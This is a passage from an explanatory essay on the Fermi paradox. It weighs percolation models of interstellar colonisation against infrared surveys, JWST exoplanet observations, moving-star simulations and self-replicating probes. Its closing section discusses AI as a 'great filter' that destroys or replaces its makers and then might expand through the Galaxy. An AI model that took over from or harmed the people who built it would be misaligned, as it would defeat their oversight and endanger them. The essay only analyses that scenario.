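That distance is eight times R. If colonists occupied 60 percent of the systems out there, no more than about one colony in 60,000 could be running such a transmitter. This limits how noisy a colonized Galaxy could be, but colonists may have no reason to aim anything so powerful at us.

### Heat from a colonized Galaxy

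A void can explain why no ships have reached us, but it doesn't block light. Civilizations that use a lot of energy must get rid of it as heat, which infrared telescopes can detect. Sandberg and colleagues report that the Ĝ infrared survey of 100,000 other galaxies found none in which a civilization was using more than 85 percent of the starlight, and only a few in which one could be using more than half. They calculate that this result raises the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy from 52 to 66 percent. The calculation assumes an even chance that civilizations using this much energy are possible and, if they are, that one intelligent species in a hundred becomes one.

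Wright points out that anyone who takes the lack of galaxy-scale engineering around us as proof that we are alone in the Milky Way should expect to see such engineering in other galaxies, unless we are alone in the universe too. The Ĝ survey looked for its most extreme form and found nothing.

The colonists in the percolation model need not use energy on that scale. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. If each of 100 billion stars had a colony that used the same amount, the colonies' combined heat would be about half a percent of the Sun's output, spread across the Galaxy. No infrared survey could detect it. The searches therefore rule out colonists who enclose most of their stars to collect the light, but have little bearing on colonists who use about as much energy as we do.

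### The nearby planets

Of the four systems Galera and colleagues name, only TRAPPIST-1 has planets known to pass in front of their star as seen from Earth. During a transit, some starlight passes through any atmosphere the planet has, and the James Webb Space Telescope can search that light for signs of particular gases. Astronomers have found no atmospheres on the three innermost planets, b, c and d, according to Scientific American's *Hints of Atmosphere on Earth-Sized Exoplanet Raise Hopes for Life*.

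The next planet, e, receives about the right amount of light for liquid water. Glidden and colleagues (2025), in *JWST-TST DREAMS*, analysed four of its transits and found that a flat line fits the spectrum adequately, which could mean bare rock, thick cloud or an atmosphere of heavy gases. They found a slight but statistically insignificant preference for methane. The main difficulty is that the star's spots alter the spectrum more than an atmosphere would. Space Daily reports that Ranjan and colleagues modelled a methane-rich version of the planet and judged the star the more likely source of the signal.

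The *JWST TRAPPIST-1 e/b Program* (2025) is observing 15 more transits of e, each close in time to a transit of b. Planet b probably has no atmosphere, so dividing one spectrum by the other should remove most of the star's contribution. *Atmosfera di casa* (Crane 2026) reports that astronomers were still waiting for confirmation of an atmosphere on e in June 2026.

The evidence is no clearer for LHS 1140 b, a larger planet orbiting an old star 49 light years away. *Helium escaping from the atmosphere of a nearby rocky exoplanet* (2026) reports helium during one transit but none during a transit in 2025. *No Helium Detected in LHS 1140 b from Four JWST NIRISS/SOSS Transits* (2026) suggests the original detection may have been spurious.

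Astronomers don't yet know whether these nearby planets have air, let alone life, so the prediction remains almost untested. Even a firm finding that they are lifeless would be only weak evidence for the percolation model. They would also be lifeless if life rarely begins, which Sandberg and colleagues think is the most likely reason for the silence.

### Searching nearby anyway

A transmitter 1,000 light years away has to be 400 times as powerful as one at 50 light years to appear equally bright. Mason and colleagues calculate that the Green Bank telescope, in the Breakthrough Listen survey, could detect a transmitter ten times as strong as Arecibo's out to about 950 light years. An astronomer who ignored everything within 1,000 light years would therefore miss any transmitter that strong or weaker. The argument for looking farther away is that a transmitter a hundred times stronger still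 would be detectable around 200 times as many stars. Whether to look near or far depends on how common weak and strong transmitters are, which nobody knows.

In practice astronomers rarely have to choose between nearby and distant stars, because an observation of a nearby star also covers the distant ones behind it. Breakthrough Listen has also searched the Galactic Centre and 97 nearby galaxies, much as Kinouchi wanted. Some of its newer searches take almost no telescope time from other astronomers. *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (Czech, MacMahon and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment that analyses signals from a South African radio telescope while others are using the telescope. The survey examines about 29,000 new stars a month, for just under five minutes each. Its target list has 32 million stars, which would take about 90 years at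 that rate.

Wright doubts that theories about the Fermi paradox should guide such work at all. Fermi asked why extraterrestrials are not obviously on Earth. The claim that we would have noticed them elsewhere needs a further assumption, which Wright thinks is false because astronomers have searched so little of the range of possible signals. He also warns against piling up assumptions about alien behaviour and then treating a search based on them as a strong test. The argument for R relies on several such assumptions, namely that colonizers exist, that colonization has a particular difficulty, and that neighbours would certainly have come.

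He does allow for theory that suggests new searches or helps to interpret null results, and the percolation paper at least attempts this. Its claim about our neighbourhood is also testable, because finding a colony 50 light years away would disprove the Proximal Fermi Paradox, although astronomers who followed the paper's advice would be unlikely to find such a colony.

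## Whether empty regions survive moving stars and self-replicating machines

Galera and colleagues don't analyse machine colonizers, and the stars in their model never move. Others have considered machines and moving stars, mostly in reply to Landis, in whose model the empty regions depend on colonies that permanently refuse to expand.

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, reran Landis's simulation with six neighbours per site and P = 1/3, changing one rule at a time. In one version, colonies have a limited lifetime. When a stay-at-home colony on the outer shell dies, the colonizers trapped behind it can escape through the gap. Expansion then fills the grid if colonies live long enough, and dies out if they don't. In another version, each colony has a 1 percent chance per step of switching between colonizing and staying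 at home. Wiley found that any chance above zero eventually fills every site.

This is a good objection to Landis, but it doesn't apply to the 2018 model, whose voids come from the barriers instead. The barriers also help answer Wiley's point that the regions reached by different civilizations overlap, so a few civilizations, perhaps only two, could together fill the Galaxy even if each leaves gaps. If some sites are hard for everyone, a second civilization will have trouble with the same ones as the first.

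### Stars that carry their colonies with them

Stars near the Sun move relative to one another at about 30 kilometres per second, or 100 light years per million years. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) simulated settlement among 10,000 moving systems. Each settled system sends a probe to the unsettled system in range that it can reach soonest, and the new settlement does the same.

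If the stars stood still, this process would have a percolation threshold. With a range of 10 light years and the Sun's local density of stars, about 38 percent of systems would have to be settleable before nearly all of them linked up. The stars' motion removes this threshold because a colony with no target in range can wait until one drifts past, which takes about 140,000 years on average if one system in ten is settleable. The fastest stars also carry their colonies forward at about 100 kilometres per second, so settlement crosses the Galaxy in 300 million years, however slow the ships are. This rough estimate leaves out the Galaxy's rotation and assumes that settlements never die, but it is only 3 percent of the Galaxy's age.

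Stellar motion severely affects the 2018 voids if the barriers belong to the stars and move with them. A settled star drifting at 30 kilometres per second crosses a round void of 1,000 cells, about 360 light years wide, in less than four million years. Many stars in such a void are easy to settle and stay empty only because hard ones surround them. Once the stars have mixed, the easy ones have settled neighbours and are soon settled too. The hard ones stay empty but are scattered among the colonies. Moving stars therefore weaken the reply in the same way as the third dimension does, because the Sun could still be hard to settle but would no longer be far from the colonies.

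### Gaps left by short-lived colonies

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues don't conclude that the Galaxy must be full, because colonies may die and suitable planets may be scarce. They call this scarcity the Aurora effect, after a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson in which a planet that looks habitable turns out to be impossible to settle. When new settlements balance deaths, the share of settleable systems that are occupied is

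X = 1 − T_l/T_s

Here T_l is the average time a colony needs to found another when empty targets are plentiful, and T_s is how long a colony lasts. Colonies that last ten times as long as T_l occupy 90 percent of settleable systems, and those that last 1.25 times as long occupy 20 percent. If colonies last less than T_l, settlement should die out. T_l is longer where settleable planets are scarce, because colonies wait longer for a target to drift into range.

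One of their examples assumes that 3 percent of systems are settleable and that colonies last a million years. Their formulas imply that about two thirds of the settleable systems are then occupied, yet Earth still has roughly a one in ten chance of going unvisited for a million years.

Some simulations also produced something closer to the voids of percolation. Colonies in these runs were so short-lived that the formula predicted none, but within small groups of unusually close stars, colonies kept resettling neighboring systems, and large empty regions surrounded these groups. In a run with a few clusters of tens of systems each, the chance of going a million years without settlement was about 89 percent.

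A million years is a short time for this purpose, and Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues chose it partly because of how long their simulations ran. If every million years carried the same independent odds, the one in ten chance of going unvisited would fall to one in ten billion over ten million years. The 89 percent chance would fall to 31 percent over the same period, and to about one in 100,000 over a hundred million years. The team expects longer simulations to show such gaps more often than this formula predicts. Their reply to Hart therefore also depends on earlier visits having left no trace. They point out that a 10,000-year settlement four billion years ago would almost certainly have left nothing in Earth's rocks. That is plausible for Earth, where geology keeps renewing the surface, but less so for the Moon.

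### What machines need

Wiley argues that settlement would move as fast as exploration if the civilization itself ran on computers. Its members could travel in the probes, whereas writers on the Fermi paradox usually imagine fast probes exploring first and slower settlers following. While the members populated a new system, the machines there would build the next ships.

Self-replicating machines could also settle more systems than living beings could. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) argues that a self-replicating probe is limited by raw material and doesn't need a habitable planet. Ellery estimates that a star needs at least about a tenth of the Sun's proportion of heavy elements, which he thinks the vast majority of stars in the Galaxy's disc exceed. In the settlement formulas, this raises the share of systems that can be settled from 3 percent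 to nearly 100. If each settled system then launches a probe every 1,000 years and stays settled for a million years, 99.9 percent of systems are occupied, and Earth's chance of being left alone for a million years is practically zero.

Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, gives a more detailed plan. His probes travel at 1 percent of light speed, can reach any star within 100 light years, and take 1,000 years to build a factory that makes more probes. The longest hop therefore takes 10,000 years of travel and 1,000 of building, and the probes explore the Galaxy in about ten million years. Barlow considers Landis's percolation a poor model for such probes because each factory can send out thousands of them, while Landis's colonies have only five or six neighbours to settle. Barlow's colonies also stay in radio contact, so they notice a region where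 several probes have failed and send others. His machines would look for voids and fill them, whereas the colonists in the 2018 model don't know that a void exists.

### The 2018 model with machine colonists

Galera and colleagues' rule, in which an attempt succeeds with probability exp(−βE), can represent machines in three ways:

- **Lower barriers E.** A star without a habitable planet may be hard for settlers but easy for a machine that needs only asteroids.
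- **Lower difficulty β.** Better technology improves the odds everywhere, and most of all at the hardest sites. Only the product βE matters, so halving every barrier has the same effect as halving β.
- **Shorter time step Δt.** Machines that copy themselves faster make more attempts per million years.

Faster copying has the least effect on whether voids survive. At β = 25, colonists would have to make an attempt every seven weeks to overcome all the barriers within ten billion years. At β = 16, one attempt every 1,000 years would be enough.

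Suppose machines have β = 5 and Δt is still 1,000 years. A single neighbouring colony would then need e^5 ≈ 148 steps on average, or 148,000 years, to settle the hardest possible site (E = 1), compared with 72 trillion years at β = 25. Averaged over all barriers, the wait at β = 5 is about 29,500 years. Machines travelling in a straight line, without avoiding the hard sites, would cover 70,000 light years in about 200 million years.

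Large voids wouldn't form at this difficulty, and existing ones would soon close. If earlier settlers had left a round void of 1,000 cells, its centre would be 18 cells from the edge. Even if all 18 had the highest possible barrier, machines would reach the centre in 2.7 million years on average. Single gaps would close too, since a site with the highest possible barrier next to one colony has only about a 0.1 percent chance of staying empty for a million years.

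The reply to Hart therefore has to explain why β would stay high when the colonists are machines. One possible reason is that copying takes many steps, all of them necessary. If it took ten separate steps, and at the worst stars each step worked only one time in twelve, machines there would fail about 60 billion times for every success, which is roughly what β = 25 implies. But this assumes the machines keep failing in the same way. If they could work out which step had failed, they could bring the missing part next time, so β would stay high only if experience didn't help them overcome the obstacle.

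Machines could also leave stars unvisited for reasons unrelated to β. Ellery discusses a built-in limit on the number of generations, like the limit on how often a human cell can divide. Barlow would have his probes request permission from home to continue, and stop building more after 1,000 years without an answer. Either rule would leave every star beyond a limited region unvisited. Hart's objection that cultures change applies less to one lineage of machines than to settlers, because all the copies share the same program. Another civilization's machines could still follow different rules.

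Wiley also considers the possibility that some probes mutate and prey on the rest. The predators can't catch probes already ahead of them in other directions, but they may stop any from getting past, which leaves an unvisited "shadow" on their far side. He thinks careful engineering would make such mutations very rare. Even if they happened, machines from another civilization could reach the shadow from a different direction.

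### From one galaxy to all of them

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends Hart's argument to the whole Universe. He considers any self-spreading expansion, by machines or otherwise, that leaves the places it reaches without observers like us. His model has three parameters: how often such an expansion starts in a galaxy, how fast it spreads, and how long after the Big Bang the first one could begin. The share of galaxies filled by today is

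f = 1 − e^(−X)

where X is the average number of expansions that would have reached a given galaxy by now, counting any that began there.

If expansions spread at a tenth of light speed and could begin as early as 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the Universe is full today if about one galaxy in a million has ever launched one. So few are enough because an expansion that began at the earliest possible time would now cover a region containing more than three million galaxies, at the density Kipping uses. Filling 99.9 percent of the Universe takes ten times as many launches, or one galaxy in 100,000. At close to light speed, one in a billion is enough to fill half. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) calls the idea that we live in a part nobody has filled yet "extremely wishful thinking".

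Kipping responds to the literature on voids by suggesting that uneven habitability, which helps create the gaps in Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues' model, is "plausibly muted for machine replication". He doesn't test this, because his model assumes that a galaxy fills completely the moment an expansion starts there or arrives from outside. That assumption excludes the voids within galaxies that percolation predicts.

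Whether this matters depends on β. At β = 5, machines fill a galaxy in a few hundred million years at most, a small part of the nine billion years that Kipping's calculation covers, so treating it as instantaneous introduces little error. If β were high enough to leave 40 percent of the stars in every filled galaxy unvisited, a random star would have a 40 percent chance of being unvisited even with f at 99.9 percent, and our own existence at such a star would be unremarkable.

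### Observers who live in the gaps

Kipping also asks what we can infer from living in an unfilled place. The answer depends on which rule we use to reason from our own existence, and he compares two.

Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. In Kipping's model, observers exist only in unfilled places, so we would find ourselves in one whether f is 1 percent or 99.9 percent. Our existence is therefore almost no evidence about f. This reasoning is close to Kinouchi's argument from our independence, and it makes percolation unnecessary in the same way.

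Under the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains weight in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. Kipping assumes that civilizations arise more often in universes where expansions start more often. If λ is the rate at which expansions start, the number of observers is proportional to

λe^(−kλ)

where k stands for everything else in the model. The first factor grows because more civilizations arise, and the second shrinks because they have less room. The product is largest when f is about 63 percent, so this rule favours a universe in which expansions are common but have left plenty of space. Kipping presents this as a heuristic, and says that nobody has a definitive theory of such reasoning.

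Kipping's preference for a partly filled universe depends on machines leaving no permanent voids. If a share v of the stars in filled galaxies stays untouched forever, the number of observers is proportional to λ[(1 − v)e^(−kλ) + v]. For any v above zero, this eventually grows with λ without limit. The self-indication assumption would then favour universes where expansions are as frequent as possible and nearly all observers live in voids inside filled galaxies.

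### If AI replaces its makers

These questions also affect what we can infer about AI from the silence. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, considers whether AI could be the "great filter", a barrier that stops intelligent life from becoming widespread. He proposes that AI develops so quickly that it destroys or destabilizes civilizations before they are securely established on more than one planet.

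One reply to Garrett's proposal is that an AI capable of destroying its makers might survive them and expand, in which case we would expect to notice the AI instead. This reply works if a capable AI takes over, but not if AI causes a collapse, such as a war, that leaves no machine able to build starships.

A void would weaken the inference from "no machines have come here" to "no AI is expanding through the Galaxy", but only very little for the kind of AI this reply concerns. An AI that could defeat a whole civilization would presumably be good at engineering, which suggests a low β, and at β = 5 the machines miss almost nothing. Kipping's result strengthens the reply further, because the AI could have started in any of millions of galaxies.

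Even if Earth is in a void, infrared telescopes would pick up the waste heat from galaxy-sized engineering elsewhere. A void therefore doesn't affect the inference from seeing no such engineering to concluding that no AI is doing it where we have looked.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, expects machines to be much less conspicuous. He argues that once AI can run mines and factories in space, a civilization could protect its knowledge by sending backups to other stars, using few of its resources. A 10-kilogram probe at 1 percent of light speed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, and a civilization that launched one a year could send probes to 10,000 nearby systems over 10,000 years. The probes would be small, often dormant, and use little power. We have found none in the solar system, and Ivliev concludes that probably no old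 civilization within reach of us ever developed this kind of industry.

Of the arguments about AI, this conclusion is the one that would be weakened most if the solar system lies in an empty region. It relies on the absence of machines here, and quiet machines elsewhere would be too faint for us to detect. Ivliev's own figures also weaken it. He estimates that controlled copying would produce between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. In a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, that is at most one star in a hundred, so the solar system could easily have no outpost even without percolation, unless the machines went on to visit the other stars.

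Ivliev's argument against assuming that every civilization would hold back doesn't depend on whether the Sun is in a void. The astronomer Sergey Popov has suggested that rational AI would see no point in a galactic empire. Ivliev agrees, but replies that this doesn't rule out sending backups, and that even if most civilizations sent none, one that did could seed a large region. Percolation describes where the machines spread after that.

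If voids were likely, they could explain the silence without a filter. Garrett's proposal would then lose some of its support, though AI would be no less dangerous to its makers. Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits for small, inactive artefacts. Finding even one alien probe there would show that the Sun has not always been in a void.
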